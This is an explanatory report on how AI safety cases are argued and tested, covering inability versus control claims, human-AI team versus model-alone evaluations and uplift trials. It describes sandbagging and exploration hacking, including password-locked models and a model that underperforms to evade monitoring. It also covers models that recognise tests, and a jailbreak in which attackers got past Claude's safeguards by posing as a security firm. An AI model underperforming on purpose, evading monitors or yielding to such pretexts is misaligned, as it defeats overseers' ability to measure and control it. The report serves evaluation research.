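The reviewers could not establish what the claim covered. "AI model" could have meant the language model alone or also the scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. The case also omitted how autonomous the system would be and how many copies would run. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether human misuse combined with scheming was in scope.

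The reviewers drew up their own description of a deployed system, with eleven components. These include the people who set tasks and approve results, the software that assembles the model's instructions, its memory, its access to tools and the monitors that watch it. By their account, DeepMind's evaluations tested only one component, the language model itself.

This is a serious gap for a claim about situational awareness, which depends partly on the information available to the model. A model may know nothing about the company using it until somebody puts an internal document into its instructions, and it may learn more over many sessions if it has a memory. Such a system could show awareness that the model alone lacked in a single session. For the same reason, the reviewers objected to DeepMind's reliance on the model lacking either stealth or awareness, and wanted the case to show that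 it lacked both. DeepMind's logic is valid if severe harm requires the model itself to have both abilities, but the reviewers' objection is that its surroundings may supply part of what it lacks.

A pure inability claim, however, needs only those of the eleven components that add to what the model can do: the memory, the tools and the software that connects them. It should leave out the reviewers and monitors, because they are there to stop the model. A control claim needs both groups. DeepMind's case left the boundary of the system vague, which made it harder to see that the argument relied on people outside the model.

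Barrett and colleagues show how a developer could be more exact. They tie RobotCorp's claim to a particular model version, scaffold and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can still propose code but cannot add it to the product until the company has repeated its checks.

### The premise about ordinary oversight

DeepMind's case cites "threat modelling and examples" for the premise that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper, only a short passage saying that companies' oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over the company. They regard this as an intuitive analogy and cite two incidents as evidence against it.

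On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, causing an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, people with ordinary access made a change without any stealth, and the normal controls failed to prevent the damage.

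Both incidents were accidents, so they don't directly refute a claim about sabotage, but they are still relevant because a deliberate change with the same effects would presumably have faced the same controls. The size of the losses supports the reviewers less well. Knight Capital lost less than the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and Shah and colleagues at DeepMind reserve "severe harm" for incidents that significantly harm humanity, which neither incident clearly did. The CrowdStrike outage is the better counterexample, but how strong it is also depends on a definition that the safety case left out.

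The premise also has to carry over from humans to AI systems, and DeepMind itself listed reasons to doubt that it does. AI agents may act faster than people can respond, have more opportunities to cause harm and produce more code than people can check closely. Economic pressure may also lead a developer to oversee them less strictly than it oversees its staff. The reviewers add that human overseers get tired and tend to trust automated systems too much. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time. A good record with human employees is therefore limited evidence about AI, though none of this shows that oversight would fail.

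### Inability or control

In their first reading, the reviewers noted that the case was presented as an inability argument but seemed to rely on control. Barrett and colleagues, some of whom worked on the review, later said more strongly that one can argue the inability case "was in fact a control case".

The stealth claim was not a pure inability claim by Balesni and colleagues' definition. It measures an ability of the model, but human oversight determines how much of that ability would be dangerous. Suppose stealth were scored from 0 to 100, the model scored 60, and getting past careful oversight took 90. The model would be unable to cause the harm. If the overseers became so overloaded that 55 was enough, the claim would be false, although the model still scored 60. The truth of a pure inability claim changes only when the model or its tools change.

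As a buyer, RobotCorp would receive Gemini 2.5 but not Google's oversight, so it could not rely on a claim that assumed that oversight. Barrett and colleagues first applied the premise to RobotCorp's case, then withdrew it because it specified no quantity and no measurement could count against it. They replaced it with a claim that RobotCorp could test, about the proportion of harmful changes its checks would catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms. This is explicitly a control claim, and RobotCorp would still have to gather the evidence for it.

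An inability case that assumes nothing about oversight would be more useful to customers because it would hold wherever they used the model. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can keep making such a case for the most capable systems. They point to the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in 2026 while breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A case based on the model's good intentions would also hold in any setting, but Barrett and colleagues know of no developer that has produced one. That leaves each customer to build its own control case.

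## How does the unit of the claim change the way the model is tested?

A developer can use the same practice exercises to test a claim about a person working with a model and a claim about the model alone, but it has to set up the tests differently. Most of the differences concern elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model so that a test does not understate what it can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a person could get out of the model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building a scaffold for it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the worst the model might do by itself in use, where inputs may trigger dangerous behaviour it never showed in testing.

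### Stand-ins for attackers and for models

A developer cannot recruit real terrorists for a test, and it cannot safely wait until deployment to see what an untrusted model does. In both cases it tests a stand-in, which Redwood Research calls a bounding adversary. The stand-in must be at least as dangerous as the attacker or model it replaces, so that if the stand-in fails, the original should fail too. Many evaluations need two stand-ins: a red team in place of human attackers, and a version of the untrusted model that the developer has made as dangerous as the original could plausibly be, for instance by training it on the harmful task.

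Judging a red team mostly means comparing its labour and skill with those of the attackers it represents. In Redwood Research's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone-wolf terrorists who might use the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. The comparison is harder for stronger attackers. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but may not match a nation state, whose abilities are classified. The comparison also goes out of date as outsiders publish better scaffolds. Redwood Research suggests rerunning the tests as methods improve, but this helps only if the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still restrict it.

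Extra labour does much less to make a model a good stand-in. If the model is holding back, 100 contractors will only collect more failures than ten would. The developer has to show that training removes the underperformance, which Redwood Research breaks into several conditions. The model must hold back on the training tasks too, or there will be nothing to correct. Holding back must also lower its training score, and the training must then change its behaviour on the test. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly picks five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back only on colluding with other AI systems, there is a 50% chance that this task will be in the test half. Training would then not correct the behaviour, and the developer would mistake a hidden ability for inability.

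Barnett and Thiergart explain why the model alone is harder to test than the human-AI team. A misuse test needs to find only the abilities that people can elicit, whereas a misaligned system might be better at using its own abilities than evaluators are at finding them. They conclude that tests can assess misuse, given enough effort, but cannot robustly assess the risk from autonomous systems. This seems right for capable models, but it is too pessimistic for a model that fails even much easier versions of the harmful task, since its real ability would have to be far above what the tests showed.

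The main test settings bear on the two kinds of claim as follows:

| Setting | Team-level claim | Model-alone claim |
|---|---|---|
| Human hints | Belong in the test if the stated person could give them | Foreign to the threat, but failure despite them is informative |
| Tools | What the person could buy, download or build | What the model would have in use or could acquire |
| Time and compute | The person's budget | Everything available to all copies of the model |
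| Motivation | Participants should be as determined as attackers | The model itself must be trying |
| Fine-tuning | Part of the threat if the person could do it | A way to stop the model holding back |
| Sandbagging | Matters if the model treats testers and attackers differently | Can invalidate the result |

### Hints

In April 2025, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on two simulated networks, one of which imitated a small online retailer. It ran each test in three ways, giving the model only the goal and a login key, adding a rough plan of attack, or adding partial code for carrying out the attack. No model completed the attack on either network unaided or with the plan, but o3 and o4-mini both did so fairly reliably with the code. On the retailer's network, they got further with the plan than unaided, but only up to the point where they had to run their own commands on the web server.

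In a loss-of-control threat, nobody gives the model a plan. A good plan should make the task easier, so a model that fails with one would probably also fail without it, which gives a conservative bound on what the model can do alone. Success with a hint doesn't show whether the model could succeed alone, because it might not have worked out what the hint supplied. OpenAI addressed that question here with unaided runs, and concluded that neither model posed a high risk of autonomous cyber operations.

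A misuse claim about experts is different, because the threat includes an expert who can write the partial code. The successes with code show that such a person could leave the rest of the attack to the model. To measure how much this helps, OpenAI would also need to know how the expert does without the model. If the claim is about a data analyst, an expert's hint is more help than the threat includes. Failure despite the hint therefore gives a conservative bound on what the analyst and the model can do together, while success leaves the claim about the analyst open.

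The conservative bound has limits. A hint does not make up for too few attempts, and one that steers the model towards a human way of working might be worse than none. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on one set of research tasks checked their score about eight times as often as the people did. Running the test both with and without hints, as OpenAI did, is therefore sensible. The o3 results are also well out of date as a guide to what models can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that Astra meets the company's Critical cyber threshold.

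Some hints belong even in a model-alone test. METR (2024), an independent evaluator, published elicitation guidelines designed mainly for autonomous abilities. They distinguish "spurious" failures, which the evaluator should fix, from real ones, which should count against the model. If a model fails because it does not know the date or how its tools work, the evaluator can add a note to every prompt. If it lacks a fact that matters only for one task, the failure is real. METR calls these recommendations reasoned guesses, but the distinction is useful because anyone deploying the model could easily add the same general note.

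METR also counts a failure as spurious when a model waits for approval or leaves part of the job for a person. In a team test this may not be a failure, because the person can approve the step or finish the job. A separate protocol from METR (2024) counts a system as autonomous if it obtains human help by itself, for instance by hiring or manipulating people. A model-alone test that gives the model no way to contact people may therefore understate what it can do.

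### Tools, time and compute

The choice of scaffold can change a result greatly. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

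For a team-level claim, the right tools depend on the attacker. AISI uses elicitation experiments partly to model attackers who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends separate tests of what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. Goemans and colleagues say that limited elicitation may be enough for unsophisticated attackers, but that sophisticated ones require the best available methods.

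This is reasonable for skills but riskier for tools, because a novice can download a scaffold that an expert built. If somebody had published the scaffold that raised GPT-4 Turbo from 5% to 71%, a data analyst with $1,000 could have used it. A safer test would give participants the best public tools and let their own lack of skill limit how well they use them.

The analyst's budget also limits the number of attempts. If each run cost $50, $1,000 would pay for 20. This limit doesn't apply to a claim about the model alone, because the developer pays for the computing power and may run thousands of copies. A model that succeeds once in a thousand runs would probably fail every run in a test of 100. But if a company gave that model 10,000 tasks a day and the model attempted the harm in each, it would succeed about ten times a day.

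### Motivation and fine-tuning

If volunteers in an uplift trial lack an attacker's motivation, the evaluator can pay for success or recruit more determined people. In a model-alone test, the model can also fail to make a full effort. METR treats giving up with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure, which the evaluator can often fix with an instruction or a little training. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, is harder to deal with because the model may hold back in ways the evaluator does not notice.

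Fine-tuning therefore serves a different purpose for each unit. For a team-level claim, it imitates something an attacker might do, so it belongs in the test if the attacker could download or steal the model's weights or use a fine-tuning service. Evaluators who can fine-tune the model have an advantage over attackers who cannot. Barnett and Thiergart think this could justify more confidence in a misuse test, but a safety case that relies on this advantage also depends on nobody stealing the weights. Goemans and colleagues point out that even with fine-tuning, evaluators may fall short of a state that has a private collection of software flaws to train on.

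In a loss-of-control threat, the model does not need anyone to fine-tune it. The evaluator does so to make the model show what it can already do. Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) sets out the assumption behind each method:

- Prompting works only if the model is not trying to game the test.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts, works only if the model lets itself succeed sometimes. A model that never makes a good attempt gives the training nothing to reward, which is called exploration hacking.
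- Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations similar to the test avoids this problem. It assumes that the model cannot manipulate how training changes it, and Hubinger expects this to stay difficult until models are well beyond human ability.

Training a model on expert demonstrations may not reveal ability above the experts' level. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* illustrates this with chess. If a model trained on grandmasters' moves still plays worse than a grandmaster, its original ability was probably below that level, but if it plays as well as a grandmaster, it may have been better all along. This matters less for inability claims because they usually set the limit at or below expert level, so matching the experts is enough to refute them. The bigger problem is that a model might fail when it imitates human hackers but succeed by a method that suits it better.

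### How well training removes sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these methods in a game between two teams. The red team trained five models, two of which performed worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The blue team had to identify the sandbagging models. It classified one of the five correctly without training the models, and two with training. Yet training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model.

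The blue team still did badly because the same training raised the scores of some honest models, which made them look like sandbaggers. That would not matter for an inability claim, because the developer needs only the highest score the model can reach, not the reason an earlier score was lower. Training on other tasks did not work, which is a more serious limitation. A developer testing for weapons-making ability might therefore need correct demonstrations of weapons-making tasks, which are dangerous to produce.

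A newer method may avoid this. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) changed one component of a model's internal activity to bring it close to an honest reference value. This recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagged and honest performance across eleven password-locked models. When they fitted the method on grade-school science questions, it also brought out hazardous knowledge the model was withholding. However, the relevant component depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the sandbagging, which a developer would not know in advance.

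Fine-tuning does not always work. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), it was the only method that brought out hidden coding ability in a more resistant kind of test model. But in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), two forms of fine-tuning raised a password-locked model's average accuracy to only 28% and 39%, while putting five worked examples in the prompt raised it to 58%. An evaluator with time should try several methods and use the best score.

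All of these models underperformed because researchers had trained them to. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that a method's success is little evidence of its strength if the test model was weak and revealed its hidden knowledge easily. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that sandbags for its own reasons might be easier to catch, because it may reveal its reasoning, or harder, because it may adapt. Fine-tuning on close demonstrations is still much better evidence for a model-alone claim than prompting alone, but nobody has shown that it would work on a capable model that actively resisted it.

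### Does sandbagging matter for misuse?

Goemans and colleagues include sandbagging in their cyber template but call it "less relevant" to a safety case that covers only misuse. A good argument for this is that attackers cannot use an ability the model hides from everybody. If a red team that is better than the attackers cannot elicit the ability, that is enough to support a misuse claim, even if the ability exists.

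The argument assumes that the model treats testers and attackers alike. A model that can recognise a test might hold back for the red team and then help a criminal, whose requests come from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. This shows that a model can often tell a test from ordinary use, though not that Opus 4.6 sandbagged.

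Suppose a model can raise a non-expert's chance of success from 2% to 12%, but gives no real help in the 80% of trial sessions that it recognises as tests. Participants with the model would succeed 4% of the time (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12%). The trial would measure an uplift of two percentage points when the true figure was ten. Participants without the model would be unaffected, so their results would not reveal the problem.

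Sandbagging can also hide an ability from some people while leaving it available to others. Taylor and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could train a model to fail dangerous-capability tests. If a password unlocked the model's full ability, anyone who knew the password could use it while the red team saw none of it. They add that a shallow attempt to delete dangerous knowledge might accidentally leave it hidden in the model, and an attacker who could fine-tune the model might recover it.

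In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra can strategically underperform without detection when the company pushes it to evade monitoring. Developers also check for sandbagging in areas where misuse is a major concern. According to *Sandbagging*, an online digest of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, 597 of the 1,000 test transcripts the company reviewed for signs of sandbagging came from biological tasks.

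Sandbagging is still a greater threat to a model-alone claim, because an ability that the model hides from every human remains available to the model. But a developer making a misuse case can dismiss sandbagging only by also claiming that the model behaves the same way for testers and attackers. A developer who cannot support that additional claim could run the misuse tests on a fine-tuned model as well, even if attackers could not fine-tune it themselves. These extra tests might count some abilities that no attacker could reach, so the developer might have to give up the inability claim earlier than necessary.

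## Does a result about a human-AI team carry over to the model alone, or the reverse?

Uplift trials are slow and expensive, so a developer that has run one will want to use the result for more than assessing misuse. If ideal users could not do a harmful task with the model's help, there would be good reason to think the model could not do it alone, but the volunteers in recent trials have been far from ideal. A developer that has only automated tests may want to infer from the model's failures that anybody using it would fail too. This assumes that people have little to add, which is often false.

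### The dominance argument

A person with access to a model can always choose to add nothing. They can type in the task, copy out the answer and submit it unchanged, and the pair then succeeds exactly as often as the model does. A person who makes the best possible use of the model therefore cannot do worse than this. If M is the model's success rate alone and T* is the pair's rate with an ideal user, then

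T* ≥ M

This is a dominance argument, because the human-AI team has every option the model has alone, and more. If even an ideal team stays below a limit, the model must too, so one uplift trial could support inability claims about both the team and the model.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give a formal account of joint decisions that includes simple relaying, which they call "full automation". The final decision always follows the algorithm, so by definition it is as accurate as the algorithm. If the questions have two possible answers, and the person follows the algorithm except for sometimes overruling it with their own answer, the pair is more accurate than the algorithm only if the person is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it.

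The inequality also matters for misuse claims, because if a model can do the task alone, an operator who can run it the same way and is willing not to interfere can get the task done too.

The argument concerns an ideal user, but a trial measures real volunteers, whose success rate may be anywhere below T*. It also assumes that the pair and the model have the same tools, time and number of attempts. If a model succeeds in 1% of independent attempts, a data analyst who can make only 20 attempts with it will succeed about 18% of the time, even if they relay everything perfectly, while the model alone would succeed about 95% of the time with 300 attempts.

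The model must also try equally hard in both settings, without sandbagging, because a user cannot use an ability that the model hides. Finally, the user must be able to describe the task completely and act on the answer quickly enough, which is easy for an exam question and harder for an intrusion into a live network.

### The case for always testing teams

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object to the habit of judging AI systems by whether a system working alone outperforms people. They think this steers developers towards replacing people, and they want evaluators to measure how much more a person can achieve with the system. They cite tests for dangerous capabilities as good practice because they regard these tests as essentially about a human-AI team. They write that looking only at the AI "would greatly underestimate the risks".

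Combined with the dominance argument, this could become an argument for testing only teams. If the pair always does at least as well as the model alone, the pair's score is the worst case and the developer needs no other score.

Kulveit and colleagues hold that testing a model alone measures something different from testing it with people, but they would still use standalone tests as a cheap first screen. They would then use simulated users for quick experiments with the design, and real participants for systems approaching release. They also outline a first study in which programmers would work on real software issues, with one condition where the AI works alone.

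Their remark about underestimating the risks is right when people supply something the model lacks. When people hinder the model, it scores higher alone, and a developer that tested only teams would underestimate what the model can do.

### Why real teams fall short of the model

Evidence that adding a person can make an AI's results worse predates current models. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI that do not generate text or images. People with AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g (the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations) of 0.64. But they did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

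*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that human-AI pairs did better than either member alone when the person was stronger than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). People could have avoided that loss by relaying the AI's answers, but evidently did not.

The pattern persists with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the data. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong. But the studies hardly overlap with those in the 2024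 review, which makes the agreement between the two reviews more convincing.

Most of this research concerns harmless tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that lessons from such tasks do not transfer readily to malicious ones, which is a good reason not to apply the averages to attackers. But the results still count against the claim that a human-AI pair always does at least as well as the model alone, because that claim is meant to hold for any task.

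Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven studies of clinicians, which show one way the loss can happen. In one study, 12 radiologists classified knee injuries on scans, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. They were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with the advice, while the AI was right 80% of the time. They correctly kept their own answer 202 times when the AI was wrong, but kept a wrong answer 238 times when it was right, so their final answers were less accurate than the AI's.

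In four of the seven studies, clinicians working with the AI failed to beat the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that the clinicians listened to the AI too little. In all four studies, they wrongly stuck to their own answer about six to eleven times as often as they wrongly gave way to the AI. Campagner and colleagues instead explain the result as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

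Sometimes the person does not give the model the whole problem. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Given the full scenarios, the three language models in the study named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, partly because participants left out symptoms. Participants who used the models included a relevant condition in their final answer less than 34.5% of the time. A control group that used ordinary sources, mostly internet search and their own knowledge, did better.

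These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The study is also relevant to Kulveit and colleagues' second stage of testing. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated users, scores rose and were only weakly related to real people's scores. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that simulations should not replace real participants.

### Biology trials in 2026

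*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with biology problems relevant to weapons. The work was entirely on computers. Participants had either internet access alone or internet access plus several leading models from mid-2025. They had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

Ten of the study's participants, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions from six test sets over two months, alternating between working with and without the models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience. They worked on longer coding tasks from two sets, and each person typically did one task, either with or without the models.

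Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, so it compares the odds of a right answer, not the share of right answers. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or to roughly three and a half times the original rate. On three of the four test sets with an expert baseline, novices with models did better than experts who had only the internet.

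The models often did better still without the novices. These are the scores on four of the written test sets:

| Test set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

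The test conditions differed, mostly in the novices' favour. On the multiple-choice sets, each model got one prompt with no worked examples, while a novice had up to an hour and a half per question, a search engine and a choice of models to consult. The novices could have matched any of those models by pasting in the question and copying the answer, but they could not know in advance which model would score highest. They also did not fully trust the models. About 83% of participants with models tried to verify the output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

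Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest exception, but it is weak evidence that the novices added something. The study used 18 of its questions, with one participant on each, so five right answers would give the novices' score of 27.8%. Four would give 22.2%, so their lead over the best model is about one question. A few participants had also found questions from this set posted in full online, so the researchers ended data collection for it early.

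The comparison on the longest task, a virology design problem, is even harder to interpret. Only the participants received the key scientific paper, but their instructions omitted a section that accounted for three of the ten marking criteria. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and refusals were scored as zero.

All the written results come from the same ten people, so they are a poor guide to how novices in general would compare with models. But they do show that a model alone can score higher than a team using it.

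In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to work in a physical laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

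This difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial was much weaker than planned, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and tended to get further through the procedures. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

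The 5.2% does not establish that the models themselves were incapable, because the trial had no model-alone arm. Adding one would have been difficult, since a language model cannot handle equipment itself. The low rate reflects what the models knew, what novices got out of them and how well the novices handled the equipment. A model that hired an experienced technician would still be limited by its own knowledge, but not by a novice's technique.

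Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' transcripts to separate these causes. They found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. To that extent, the team's failure was also evidence about the mid-2025 models. The researchers could not learn this from the completion rate and had to assess the models' advice separately. They also found that models from 2026 gave better advice, which limits what the trial implies about current systems.

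### Three arms and the synergy ratio

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a trial with three arms: people alone with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Comparing the last two would show directly whether the team or the model does better. Without the AI-alone arm, a developer cannot tell whether a good team score comes from collaboration or from participants passing on what the model produced.

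The three scores give two ratios. The uplift ratio U compares people with and without the AI, while the synergy ratio S compares the pair with its stronger member:

S = (human with AI) / max(human alone, AI alone)

A value above 1 means the pair beats both of its members. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Zhang and colleagues' novices scored 10.4% alone and 41.3% with models, while the models averaged 41.1% alone. So U is about 4 and S is about 1, which means the novices gained a great deal from the models but, on average, added almost nothing to them. The novices may have just relayed the models' answers, or they may have corrected some errors and introduced about as many.

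In an invented example, a person succeeds at a harmful task 5% of the time, the model alone 40% and the two together 25%. U is 5 and S is 0.625. If the developer has set a limit of 30%, the team is within it although the model alone exceeds it, so an inability claim based on that limit would be true of the team but not of the model. The team could score 25% if the person relied on the model in four of every seven attempts and on their own work in the other three (4/7 × 40% + 3/7 × 5% = 25%).

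A developer that had run only the uplift trial would report that the system was within the limit. That would be wrong for loss of control, because no novice would be interfering with the model. It would also be unreliable for misuse, because although it is true of the volunteers, an attacker could learn to stop interfering and would then get 40%.

A live hacking contest suggests that people do learn to delegate work to an AI, at least under pressure. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) followed 41 players who had an AI assistant during a 24-hour event. Teams handed over larger parts of the work as the contest went on, but their prompting still held them back. The researchers also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges, and the best agent scored enough to take second place, for about $96 in model fees. The players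 worked by chat while the agents ran their own tools, so the gap between players and agents reflects the software as well as the people. An attacker could set up such an agent too, so its score is also relevant to misuse.

S can mislead anyone carrying a result from one unit to the other. Suppose an expert succeeds 60% of the time, the model 20% and the pair 50%. The pair does much better than the model and worse only than the expert, but S is 0.83, which can look like another case of a team scoring below its model. To know whether a team result is a safe upper limit on the model, the developer has to compare the pair with the model directly, so a report should give all three scores as well as the ratios. Testing the model alone takes little extra work because it needs no participants.

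### From the model to the team

A model's failure when working alone is poor evidence about a team, as the earlier example of a four-step attack showed. In this invented variant, the steps are again independent, but the model occasionally manages the last one:

| Step | Model | Person | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| 4 | 5% | 80% | 80% |
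| Whole task | 3.6% | 2.2% | 58% |

Either member alone would look harmless under a limit of 30%, but a team that gives each step to the better member reaches nearly twice the limit, and S is about 16. The result depends on how well the person divides the work. A person who does one of the model's steps brings the pair down to about 19% (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8), back under the limit. A person who leaves everything to the model gets 3.6%. The experiments in *AutoAnalysis* give this some support, because pairs did better relative to their stronger member where people and AI had divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues describe that finding as exploratory, and other features of the experiments might explain it.

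The model's own score can also change suddenly. If its success rate on the last step rose from 5% to 50%, its score on the whole task would jump from 3.6% to 36%, while the team's would stay at 58%. A developer that tracked only the model's score would see almost no danger until that jump, even though a team with a competent human had been over the limit all along.

In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them roboticists, into a team with access to its Claude models and a team without. Both teams had to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in their account of the project's second phase that Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone and got stuck on connecting to the robot. Yet the team using it finished four of the tasks in 181 minutes, against 361 for the team without it, and completed a fifth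 that the other team did not. Opus 4.1's inability to program the robot alone therefore did not carry over to the team using it.

There was only one team in each condition, so the times are rough. But in 2026 a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the same four tasks in under ten minutes, an improvement too large to put down to chance. A researcher plugged in the laptop and approved the model's commands but gave no other help. Less than a year after the first experiment, the human team's result was far too low an estimate of what a model could do on these tasks. Neither the original teams nor Opus 4.7 got the robot to retrieve the ball by itself, which was the final goal.

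A developer can learn more from a model-alone test by scoring each step as well as the whole task. If the model is no better, faster or cheaper than the person at any step, the person has little to gain from handing work over. If the model is better at some steps, the developer can take the higher of the two success rates at each step and multiply them together, as in the last column of the table, for a first estimate of how often a well-organised pair could succeed. Evaluators' hints also help, because they show how far the model gets once somebody has dealt with the part it finds hard.

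However, pairs can sometimes beat this estimate, which assumes that two parties working on the same step do no better than the stronger of them. In the largest of the studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, endoscopists judged video clips of growths in the bowel with the help of a real AI tool. The endoscopists were right 77% of the time alone, the AI 73% and the two together 80%. In 245 of the 1,371 cases where the endoscopist's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong, the endoscopist's final answer was right. Some of these corrections may have come simply from taking a second look, but a developer that estimated the pair's ability from their separate scores would have missed them, and would need a trial with real people to find out how much they add.

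## Which threats fit neither assumption about the human?

The labels "misuse" and "misalignment" identify only who means harm, but how much a person adds to a model depends on which parts of the work the person does. Anyone who uses these labels to decide whether an inability claim should cover the model alone or the human-AI team has to assume that a malicious operator does a good part of the work and that a misaligned model gets no human help. In incidents and tests from 2025 and 2026, some operators did very little, and a person unknowingly helped a model that nobody had told to do harm.

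### An operator who supplies little more than a goal

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and broke into a small number of the targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack, such as approving the move from scouting a target to attacking it.

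The campaign counts as misuse under any definition, but its operators hardly resemble the participants in an uplift trial, who put questions to a model through a chat window and do the rest themselves. The attackers picked the targets, built software that ran Claude as an agent, and approved the main steps. They also got past Claude's safeguards by telling it that it worked for a security firm and was testing defences. An inability claim sets the developer's safeguards aside, so it need not count that deception as a contribution, but it does need to count the attackers' other work.

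A model-alone test may not come close enough even if people did only 10% to 20% of the work, because their share of the work is a poor guide to how much the outcome depended on them. In the invented four-step attack, having a person do one step raised the success rate from 3.6% to 58%. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work, so somebody had to check its claims. Nobody can rerun the campaign without its operators to see how far Claude would have got.

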